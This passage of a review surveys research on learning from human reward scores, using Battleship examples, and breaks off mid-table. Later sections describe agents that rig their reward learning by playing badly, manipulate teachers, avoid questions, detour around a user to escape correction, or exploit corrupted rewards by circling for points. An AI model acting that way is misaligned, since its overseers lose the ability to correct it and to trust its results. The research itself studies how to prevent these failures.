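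Wang and colleagues estimate the matrix by collecting several rewards for the same move in the same state and treating the most common one as true. This requires the true reward to be the same every time. In Battleship the ships move between games, so a teacher can correctly give different scores to the same shot on the same grid.

A designer can instead measure the error rates on examples with known answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a method for training language models, uses a small calibration set to estimate one pair of error rates for the whole task. It first converts each graded score to one of two values, which loses any information the finer grades would have added.

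A single pair of error rates can also be too simple, because some items are harder to judge than others. A shot beside a sunken ship is easy to recognise as bad, but the same person might give different scores to a reasonable guess that missed. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate error rates for each item, using a small set of reliable labels as a guide.

They compared this with a version that used one error rate for everything. They measured the share of variation in the correct labels that the trained model explained. This share is negative if the model does worse than always guessing the average.

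| Dataset | No correction | One error rate | Rate for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Using a single error rate helped in all three datasets, but using separate rates helped much more. Pan and colleagues had created the errors by changing labels at rates that differed from item to item, so the test suited their method. They also reserved 5% of the original labels as reliable examples, and all the labels were binary.

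### Fewer errors or more feedback

A teacher with limited time can score every move quickly or score fewer moves carefully. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) studied a similar choice in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, using a simulated robot that had to clean a table. A program that already knew the task suggested actions to the learner. The researchers varied how often it gave advice and how often the advice was right, and trained 100 learners in each setting.

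The accuracy of the advice mattered much more than its frequency. When learners received advice on a quarter of the moves and it was right 80% of the time, they did about as well as learners without advice. When it was right 95% of the time, they did nearly as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often made little difference, and when it was right only 75% of the time, extra advice slightly reduced the reward. Perfect advice helped a lot even when learners followed only a quarter of it.

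The result may not apply fully to human scores. A wrong suggestion could make the robot fail immediately, in which case it lost 1 point and had to start again, while a wrong score in Battleship does not by itself waste a shot. The learners also had no estimate of how reliable the advice was, whereas Advise, which was given its teacher's reliability, benefited even from labels that were right only 55% of the time.

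When a learner has no such estimate, a teacher who is unsure about a shot may do better to leave it unscored, but Ford's participants did not have that option.

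## Positive bias, drift and disagreement between teachers

Systematic errors in human scores, which are consistent departures from the scoring the designer intended, do not cancel out when scores are averaged. If a teacher scores every shot 0.2 too high and also makes random errors of 0.3, averaging a hundred scores for the same kind of shot reduces the random part to 0.03 but leaves the 0.2. Systematic errors hardly affect some learners but cause others to learn to do the opposite of what the teacher wants.

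### More praise than criticism

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Eighteen people gave the robot scores anywhere from −1 to +1 by dragging the mouse up for praise or down for criticism. On average, 69.8% of a participant's scores were positive.

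Most participants already favoured positive scores in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. This is stronger evidence of a bias than the overall share, which could be high because a robot that does most things right deserves mostly positive scores. Knox and Stone found the same tendency in data from two earlier experiments, where 45 of 46 people gave more positive than negative reward in total. Eight of the 46 were teaching a Tetris program that could not clear even ten lines in a game.

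Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations for the positive bias. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may stop using negative scores because the robot does not visibly react to them. If the second explanation is right, a robot that immediately undoes a criticised action should receive more balanced scores, and the researchers planned to test this.

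Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Human Inputs in Interactive Machine Learning for Human Robot Interaction*, gave twenty people a slider to score actions in a similar cake-baking task. Of 7,364 scores, 2,653 were +1, 1,337 were 0 and 899 were −1, so the highest score was about three times as common as the lowest. The researchers conclude that people used the slider only to mark actions as good, neutral or bad. That conclusion is too strong, since about a third of the scores had other values, but most people made little use of the fine scale. They had only two seconds to score each action, and a slider makes the extremes easy to reach. Ford's participants typed their scores, so they may have used the scale differently.

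### When slow play pays

A learner that adds up its scores can be badly misled by generous ones. Suppose a Battleship teacher gives +1 for each of the 20 hits and the same score m for every miss. A game of N shots then has a return of

$$G=20+m\,(N-20)$$

| Score for a miss | Return from a 60-shot game | Return from an 80-shot game |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.0 | 20 | 20 |
| +0.1 | 24 | 26 |

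An agent that receives −0.1 for each miss does better by finishing quickly, but if it receives +0.1, its best strategy is to fire at every square of water before sinking the last ship. Ford's participant who gave negative scores to only 15.05% of shots may have created this incentive to prolong the game. If the learner adds the scores to the software's rewards with equal weight, a teacher's +0.1 for a miss cancels the software's −0.1, and any higher score rewards slow play.

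The teacher in the last row may know perfectly well that hits are better than misses. Suppose the intended scores were +0.8 for a hit and −0.1 for a miss, and the teacher added 0.2 to both out of kindness. The gap between them is still 0.9, so the shift looks harmless. But the agent collects it once per shot:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}(r_t+c)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}r_t+cN$$

The intended scores add up to 12 for the 60-shot game and 10 for the 80-shot game. The shift of 0.2 per shot adds 12 to the first total and 16 to the second, so the 80-shot game now ranks higher, with 26 against 24. If every game lasted 100 shots, the shift would add 20 to each total and keep their order the same.

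The 1999 theorem on reward shaping doesn't cover a constant bonus c in a game that ends. The bonus has the form the theorem requires, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but the theorem also requires the potential to be zero when the game ends.

Discounting limits the damage. Suppose the agent has worked out where the last ship square is. Hitting it now is worth 1, while wasting a shot first is worth m + γ, so wasting shots pays if

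$$m>1-\gamma$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, any score above +0.01 for a miss makes the agent stall. The threshold is +0.1 for a factor of 0.9 and +0.3 for 0.7. With a factor of 0, as in TAMER, the agent would stall only if a miss scored more than a hit.

The other ways of using scores have different weaknesses. In TAMER, raising all the predictions by 0.2 does not change which move ranks highest. But a kind of move that nobody has scored keeps its initial prediction, usually 0, so a mediocre move with a generous +0.1 can stop the agent from trying anything new. In COACH, a constant shift in the scores averages out over the moves the policy might choose and only makes the updates noisier. With a cut-off at zero, Advise would record a mistake as "right" if a generous teacher scored it above zero, so the designer would need to set the cut-off separately for each teacher.

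### Loops that avoid the goal

In many tasks, the agent can keep the game going forever. Knox and Stone call a sequence of moves a positive circuit if it returns to its starting point with a positive total score. Without discounting, repeating the circuit earns an unlimited return, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per move is still worth about 50. In Battleship, the agent eventually runs out of unshot squares, so it can stall forever only if repeated shots also earn positive scores.

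To see how often this happens, they took models of the scores that 19 people had given in a task where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained new agents to maximise the predicted scores with various discount factors. With no discounting, the agents trained on all 19 models got the worst possible result, never reaching the top within the 400-step limit. With a factor of 0.99, the same happened for 18 of the models. For every model, the agent collected more predicted reward with no discounting than with a factor of 0, so the agents failed at the task because they were good at maximising the scores.

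The 19 people had originally taught agents that chose actions to maximize only the next score, and they might have scored a more far-sighted agent differently. So in a second experiment, 42 people taught agents with discount factors from 0 to 1. They pressed one key for +1 and another for −1 to guide a robot through a small maze, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Agents with a factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than agents with a factor of 0.9 or 1. The scores of 35 people contained at least one positive circuit. Even among people who gave more punishment than reward, half created one.

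A short-sighted agent avoids these loops, but its teacher has to supervise every step. Knox and Stone also tried making the task continuous, so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start with more rewards to collect. In this version, agents trained by 107 new teachers did about equally well with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the shortest route after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower factors.

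The same change would help in Battleship. If a new board follows immediately after each game, the agent should maximise its average score per shot:

$$\frac{20+m(N-20)}{N}=m+\frac{20(1-m)}{N}$$

The average score per shot falls as N rises, provided that a miss scores less than a hit. With misses at +0.1, 60-shot games average 0.40 per shot and 80-shot games average 0.325, so faster play again scores higher. This works only if the agent gives enough weight to scores on the next board. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score 60 shots away counts for 55% of its value, but with 0.9 it counts for only 0.2%. Ford's formula adds up scores only to the end of each game, so it would need to be changed to include the next board.

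The maze had only 30 positions, and the learner updated its estimates for all of them about 40 times per move. Most games have too many positions for this. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mainly updated positions near the robot, the median number of moves before it first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250, even in the continuous version. They suspect that positive scores led the learner to rate familiar positions above distant ones, which still had their initial value of 0.

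Another idea is to make every score negative, so that the agent always benefits from finishing. But then it will end the task any way it can, including by failing. A Battleship agent that loses points for every shot, hits included, would do best by losing to its opponent as quickly as possible.

### Scores for the wrong move

Teachers also give scores for actions that the agent has not taken yet. In Sophie's Kitchen, participants could click on an object to show that a score was about it. For eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of these scores were about the object the robot had just used. Fifteen participants scored the bowl or tray while it was still empty on the shelf, where a positive score could only mean that the robot should pick it up. They did this even though the instructions described the scores as feedback.

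The robot's algorithm credited every score to what the robot had just done. A person who rewarded the empty bowl to say "use this next" might therefore have unintentionally rewarded the robot for turning towards the shelf or putting down the eggs. A Battleship teacher might give a miss +0.5 because the next square contains a ship, and the learner would treat the miss as a good shot. A separate button for suggesting a square would keep advice out of the scores, if people remembered to use it.

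If the agent doesn't wait for its teacher, reaction time causes the opposite problem. A score arrives after the agent has moved on, and a simple program credits it to the wrong move. Collecting more scores doesn't help, because they all arrive late.

Knox and Stone dealt with this by assuming that each key press referred to something that happened 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. Their robot moved every 0.8 seconds. If a teacher presses +1 0.3 seconds into a move, the score could refer to any moment from 0.1 seconds before that move started to 0.15 seconds after. The program therefore gives 0.4 of the score to the previous move and 0.6 to the current one.

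This works only if the assumed range suits the teacher. If a teacher takes 0.6 seconds to judge a move, the agent will often credit the score to the next move. In the exchange Ford describes, the agent waits for a score after each shot, which avoids the problem but slows teaching.

### When a teacher's standards change

Drift is a change over time in how a teacher scores the same behaviour. The virtual dog experiment showed that scores can depend on how well the agent has been performing. Yu's participants often scored the same clips differently in the second half of a session. Teachers may also get bored over months.

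In an early example of this, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues ran a program called Cobot in a text-based online community in 2000 (*Cobot*). Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, suggesting a topic or starting a word game, and anyone present could reward or punish it. In five months, it took 63,123 actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, from 254 users.

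Cobot learned the tastes of its most dedicated teachers even though the average reward fell during the experiment, which would normally mean that the program was getting worse. One user, who gave feedback 594 times, clearly preferred the word game, and Cobot's policy for that user chose it with probability 0.99.

Isbell and colleagues offer two reasons for the decline. Users grew tired of actions they had enjoyed when they were new, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback. The evidence for boredom is mostly the researchers' own experience of the community, and they say it is difficult to measure. The evidence that satisfied users stopped giving feedback is better, because two users with strong preferences gave less and less of it while Cobot was adapting to them. In either case, a designer who used average reward to decide when to stop training would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

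Feedback can also become more frequent. In Sophie's Kitchen, participants gave increasingly more scores per action over at least the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues think people gave more because they realised that their scores were working.

A learner can follow a drifting teacher by giving recent scores more weight. The simplest way is to move the estimate a fixed fraction α towards each new score:

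$$\hat h\leftarrow\hat h+\alpha\,(h-\hat h)$$

Suppose a teacher gives near misses +0.3 for ten scores, then becomes stricter and gives them −0.1 for the next ten. The plain average of all twenty scores is +0.1. With α = 0.2, an estimate that had settled at +0.3 falls to about −0.06 after the ten stricter scores, close to the new standard.

However, random error never disappears, no matter how many scores the teacher gives. With α = 0.2, the error in the estimate settles at a third of the error in a single score (0.1 if σ = 0.3), which is no better than averaging nine scores. A larger α follows drift faster but lets in more noise. The method also gives the latest scores the most weight, which is wrong if the teacher has simply become tired.

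### What silence means

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argued in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) that what a learner should conclude from silence, such as that of Cobot's satisfied users, depends on the teacher. Some people praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence means "wrong", while others only punish, so their silence means "right".

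The researchers asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield, using one key for reward and another for punishment. A longer article by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, gives the number of training sessions in which people used each strategy:

| Strategy | Correct actions | Incorrect actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
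| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

Most sessions therefore followed a strategy in which silence was informative. Loftin and colleagues compare this to a common way of training real dogs, with many treats and very little punishment, where the dog learns that it made a mistake when the trainer withholds a treat.

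Their model of the teacher has three settings. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems incorrect with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^{+}+\varepsilon\mu^{-}$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{incorrect})=\varepsilon\mu^{+}+(1-\varepsilon)\mu^{-}$$

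A reward-focused teacher with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 stays silent after 26% of correct actions and 74% of incorrect ones, so each silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about 2.8. A balanced teacher with μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1 stays silent after 10% of both kinds, so silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

Their first algorithm, SABL, uses this model to find the most likely correct action in each situation. In a study with 126 people, the dog learned the right response to all twelve situations in 53% of sessions with SABL. With two algorithms that averaged rewards as numbers, it did so in 17% and 19% of sessions. One of these algorithms ignored silence and the other counted it as 0.

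SABL's advantage came from treating rewards and punishments as evidence instead of quantities to average, or from smaller differences such as counting only the last key press after each action. Silence does not explain the advantage, because the researchers set SABL to expect a balanced teacher, so it learned nothing from silence either.

A second algorithm, I-SABL, also infers the teacher's strategy. Once explicit feedback has shown which actions are correct in some situations, it can check whether silence is more common after correct or incorrect actions, and use this to interpret silence in other situations. In a study with 43 people, the dog learned everything in 50% of I-SABL sessions and 23% of SABL sessions. This comparison isolates the value of interpreting silence. All the participants came from dog-training forums, and the researchers say such people were more likely to use reward-focused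 strategies, so the gain may be smaller with other teachers.

These results support the view that people's rewards are often messages about what is correct rather than points for the agent to accumulate. If a teacher rewards each step towards a goal and ignores each step away from it, an agent that adds up rewards can go back and forth for ever, like the bicycle that rode in circles. An agent that treats each reward as a sign that the step was correct has no reason to go back and earn it again. Repeated rewards only make it more certain that the forward step is correct, so it takes that step.

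Ford's participants had to score every shot, so they could not stay silent. But a score of 0.0 could be as ambiguous as silence, since one person might give it to a reasonable miss and another to a shot that deserved no praise.

### Combining teachers with different standards

Conventions also differ about what deserves partial credit, as the Set experiment showed, and Yu's participants often disagreed about the same clips. Putting everyone's scores together can then lead to a conclusion that none of the teachers would accept. Suppose two teachers both score near misses 0.3 above plain misses, but one of them is stricter:

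| | Near miss | Plain miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient teacher | +0.2 (2 scores) | −0.1 (8 scores) |
| Strict teacher | −0.4 (8 scores) | −0.7 (2 scores) |
| Average of all scores | −0.28 | −0.22 |

The combined average favours plain misses because the strict teacher happened to score most of the near misses. The same thing would happen if a single teacher became stricter halfway through while the agent was improving.

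Isbell and colleagues avoided this by running a separate learner for each of Cobot's users and choosing actions from a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. This also stopped the most active users from dominating. But each learner had only one person's feedback, and 218 of the 254 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer, so Cobot learned hardly any preferences for most people.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, keep each teacher's scores apart but still combine their judgements. They used the scores that fifty people had given in the GUIDE experiment, but changed the network that takes over when the person leaves. In Pref-GUIDE, it learns from comparisons instead of the scores themselves:

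1. It takes ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds of play. Each score comes with a short clip of what the agent saw and did.
2. It compares every pair of clips among the ten, which gives 45 comparisons. The clip with the higher score wins, but if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the comparison is a tie.
3. It moves forward by one score and repeats the process.
4. It trains a separate reward model for each teacher on that teacher's comparisons.
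5. All fifty reward models then vote on each pair of clips. If 30 prefer clip A, 10 prefer clip B and 10 see a tie, A gets (30 + 5)/50 = 0.70 of the vote.
6. It trains a final reward model on these vote shares, and the agent continues learning from that model.

At two scores a second, ten minutes of teaching gives 1,200 scores and about 10,800 different pairs. A teacher who gradually becomes stricter barely affects these comparisons, because the scores in each pair are given within five seconds of each other and standards change little in that time. Differences in strictness between teachers don't matter, since the method never compares one person's score with another's. In the table above, both teachers would vote for near misses.

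The reward models use the earlier noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, so the probability of preferring one clip to another depends only on the difference between the clips' learned rewards.

Ji and Chen tested the method on the same bowling and maze games as GUIDE. After the person stopped, agents continued for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. Each result was averaged over five training runs. With the 15 people who scored highest in cognitive tests, reward models trained on one person's comparisons outperformed GUIDE in all three games. With all fifty people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, so turning scores into comparisons does not make up for poor feedback.

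The version with voting did better than GUIDE in every game, for both groups of people. In the two maze games, it also beat an agent trained on a reward experts had designed from exploration and distance to the target. The paper presents these results as learning curves rather than a table of scores, so it is hard to state the size of the improvement.

Voting gives each agent the benefit of fifty people's feedback, so some improvement is unsurprising. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons is a fairer baseline because it uses the same data. It did better than voting in bowling but worse in both maze games. A simple majority vote, which ignores how close the result was, also did worse than vote shares. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the five-second windows or the ties.

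The evidence that drift was the original problem is weaker. Ji and Chen show that many similar clips received very different scores at different times, but random error would have the same effect. Comparing clips from the same few seconds helps with drift but not with random error.

### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons discard the size of the difference between scores, which an agent needs to weigh risks. Suppose shot A has a 30% chance of a hit and otherwise ends in a plain miss, while shot B has a 10% chance of a hit, an 80% chance of a near miss and a 10% chance of a plain miss. A hit scores +1.0 and a plain miss −0.6.

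| Score for a near miss | Average score for A | Average score for B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.36 |

The teacher's order of preference is the same in both rows, but shot B has the higher average in the first row and shot A in the second. A learner given only the order cannot determine which shot the teacher would want.

Vote shares restore some information about the size of a reward difference, but they reflect how many teachers agree, which may not match how much better the teachers think one outcome is. A share of 0.9 leads to a reward difference of about 2.2, and a share of 0.6 to a difference of 0.4. If all fifty teachers agree that a near miss is very slightly better than a plain miss, the learner will conclude that it is much better.

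Comparisons also do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same. This removes a teacher's positive bias from the data, but the reward model may still give misses positive rewards. In a game whose length depends on the agent, the agent could then collect more reward by playing slowly. The designer can prevent this by fixing the zero point, for example by subtracting a constant so that an ordinary miss is worth −0.1.

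Voting also does not remove errors that most teachers share. If nearly everyone gives credit for shots beside a ship without checking whether it has already sunk, the fifty models will all reproduce that mistake.

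## When the learner's play changes the scores it receives

The scores people give depend partly on how the agent has been playing, as the virtual dog experiment showed. An agent that infers a reward function while it plays therefore influences the scores it learns from. It can use that influence to learn more about what the teacher wants, but it may also get more reward by making the teacher easier to please.

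### Learning more by taking part

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches an expert who acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is often a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows a robot where the spare coffee is. They propose CIRL, a game in which only the human knows the reward function, but the human and the robot receive the same reward, so both gain if the human teaches well. The robot starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it after each of the human's actions.

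In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who considers only the first turn makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that expects this kind of expert infers that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02 on the first turn, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

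In the best solution for the pair, the human makes one paperclip and one staple whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, making only staples would lead to the same total, because 92 staples at 51/92 each are worth 51, and 51 paperclips and 51 staples are together worth 51 too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had significantly less regret when it learned from demonstrations designed to teach than when it learned from expert demonstrations. But the simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret each demonstration, which most people would not.

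The learner can also make the human's behaviour more informative. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that announces its policy at the start of each round to a partner who knows the reward function and then responds. Because the learner's policy affects what the partner's actions can achieve, the learner in effect designs the partner's environment. In one test, the players move a cart around a 7×7 maze to collect three rewards. The partner steers the cart and is the only one who knows where the rewards are. At each step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart. Unlocking different doors makes the partner take different paths, and each new path can rule out reward functions that were consistent with the earlier paths.

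They prove that if the learner can create any environment and the partner responds optimally, a single response can identify the reward function, except for its scale and zero point. The right environment depends on the unknown reward function, so the learner can't choose it at the start, but it can check any particular guess in one round. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption about environments very strong. But even a small change to the rules can help. For example, the two Battleship reward functions lead to different play once the player is allowed to quit.

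In the experiments, a learner that kept changing its policy had much lower regret after a few rounds than one that saw only the partner's response to its first policy. When the partner made mistakes, extra observations in the same environment helped, but observations in new environments helped much more. The partners were simulated, and each result is an average of only five or ten runs.

An agent that learns from scores can do something similar by choosing which shots the teacher judges. If it is unsure whether a teacher values information or just likes near misses, it could fire an open-water shot whose score would distinguish between the two.

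### When a bad start pays

Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied the risk in a 2016 workshop paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, says the paper examines the incentives of an agent that learns a reward function while maximising it, and suggests some ways to reduce the incentive to manipulate the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), sets out a fuller theory.

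They define a learning process ρ as a rule that turns a complete history of actions and observations, h, into probabilities for reward functions. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

The history determines both the reward function R and how well the agent has done under it. The agent can therefore raise V either by playing better or by playing in a way that makes an easier reward function more likely.

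Suppose a Battleship teacher gives +1 for each of the 20 hits. If the agent opens well, the teacher expects good play and wants every miss to count −0.5. If the agent wastes ten shots at the start, the teacher expects less and wants every miss to count only −0.1. The agent applies whichever penalty it learns to the whole game.

| Opening | Length of game | Return by the strict standard | Return by the generous standard | Standard the agent learns | Return the agent counts |
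|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 shots | 5 | 17 | Strict | 5 |
| Bad | 60 shots | 0 | 16 | Generous | 16 |

The good opening is better by either standard, but an agent that can predict the teacher's reaction chooses the bad one because it scores 16 instead of 5. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty".

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. In symbols, the process is unriggable if

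$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. Our example is riggable because the average is the strict standard after a good opening and the generous one after a bad opening.

A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the agent only discovers facts that its actions cannot change:

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

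Here μ is a possible environment, including the teacher. Suppose the teacher chose one of the two standards before the game, with equal probability, and keeps to it. The agent then expects a miss to count −0.3 on average, whichever opening it plays. The good opening has an expected return of 11 and the bad one 8, so the agent chooses the good opening.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still allow manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

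Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after each history. The two processes lead to the same best policy, so the chess agent behaves no better, but we could also describe its behaviour as honest learning about a different, and possibly strange, set of reward functions.

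### Pointless questions and avoided ones

The paper tests these ideas with a simulated child on a small grid who can become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money earns a reward of 10 if banker is the right career, and collecting a stethoscope earns a reward of 1 if doctor is the right one. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and gives each career a probability of one half if it asks neither.

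The researchers compare it with a counterfactual agent, for which the right career is the one the mother would name if asked. They treat that answer as correct when they calculate the true return.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Return it expects | Its true return | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
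| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent can already predict the mother's answer but must go and hear it before it counts. In the second, the agent avoids a question because the answer would lower its return. The third process is unriggable, and the agent's low true return there depends on the decision to treat the mother as the authority.

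The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In our Battleship example, the designer could define the correct standard as the one the teacher would have after a good opening. A bad opening would then not change the standard, so the agent would have no reason to choose it. But the agent would need to predict what the teacher would have thought in a game that never happened.

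A simpler option is to collect all the scores in advance, on recordings of another player's games. The agent could not affect those scores, but it also could not choose informative shots. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict, in that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

### Would a sensible learner manipulate its teacher?

In an earlier LessWrong post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) started an argument about this by claiming that a CIRL robot could force a human to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

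Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a Bayesian learner would not do this. In the usual model, the human's preferences exist before the robot acts, and the human's answers are evidence about them. If the robot knows that its own action produced an answer, it learns nothing about the preferences from that answer. If it doesn't know this, it has no reason to take the action to get the answer. Christiano said he could not construct a Bayesian learner between these two cases.

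A commenter, jessicata, made the same point with numbers that we can apply to Battleship. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 40% chance that the teacher's true standard is generous, and assumes that the scores reflect the true standard 80% of the time after any opening. It then expects generous scores with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 whichever opening it plays, so the bad opening wastes ten shots without making generous scores more likely.

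Armstrong answered that a learner might use one model to predict people and another to interpret them. If the second model assumes that people are always rational, the learner will conclude that someone who claims to be happy at gunpoint enjoys being threatened. Christiano and jessicata thought this design was strange and that nobody had recommended it. Armstrong replied that he had not seen a decent Bayesian alternative, and Christiano agreed that it is very hard to specify how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

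Christiano's argument is convincing for a learner with a single model in which preferences come first, which is essentially the uninfluenceable case in the later paper. But it doesn't cover agents that take scores at face value, as Ford's probably did. If bad openings led to higher total scores, a policy-gradient agent would gradually play them more often, without needing to predict the teacher's reaction. However, it would need far more than Ford's twenty teaching games to learn this pattern.

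A learner can also go wrong by protecting its current best guess. Arbital, an online reference work, describes a delivery robot that assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting a parcel at home and 40% to the office. The robot acts on the more likely option. If its route passes the user, it will detour to avoid them, because a correction would make it deliver to the office, which has no value under its current reward function.

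The page suggests two solutions. The robot could learn that the user would disapprove of the detour, or its goal could be whatever the user turns out to want, given all the evidence the robot will ever receive. With the second solution, if a correct delivery is worth 1, meeting the user raises the robot's expected reward from 0.6 to 1, so it has a reason to seek them out. The page concludes that the problem is worth thinking about but not a serious obstacle.

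### Rewards that are wrong in some places

Even a learner that treats scores only as evidence can fail if the scores are wrong in ways it cannot detect. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this by giving each state s a true reward and a corruption function C that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)$$

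The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the observed one. Both range from 0 to 1. They are equal in most states but may differ greatly in a few. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and lost every race. Its observed reward was about 20% higher than a winning strategy's, but the true reward for circling was zero.

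If nothing is assumed about the corruption, worst-case regret in this model is at least half of the worst possible regret. This is the impossibility result that Armstrong and Mindermann used. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both.

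Suppose that over t steps the best policy in the first world earns M, the worst earns m and the agent earns G. In the mirror world, the best policy earns t − m and the agent earns t − G. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so its regret is at least (M − m)/2 in at least one of the worlds.

Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption is rare, with some states safe and at most q of the others corrupt. They show that a Bayesian agent trying to maximise the true reward can still have almost the worst possible regret. If a corrupt state appears to give a high reward and the agent can observe that reward only from inside the state, no other observation contradicts it.

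Richer feedback can solve this problem by letting the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. The agent then needs either one report from a safe state or reports from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, for example, reports from five states are enough, because at least three are correct and must agree. This assumes that the correct reports contain no random error.

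Everitt and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot check rewards in this way and that CIRL sometimes can. Careful human evaluations in a safe setting are more promising. In Battleship, a teacher could review the recorded shots after the game with every sunken ship clearly marked. This review would catch positive scores given by mistake for wasted shots.

When richer feedback is unavailable, the agent can choose less greedily. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, instead of always going to the highest. If high rewards are common and corrupt states are rare, it will probably pick a good state. With a suitable δ, its average regret per step is at most

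$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

where |S| is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. Picking at random also reduces selection error.

The researchers tested this on a grid with one or more goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values. The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs.

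| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
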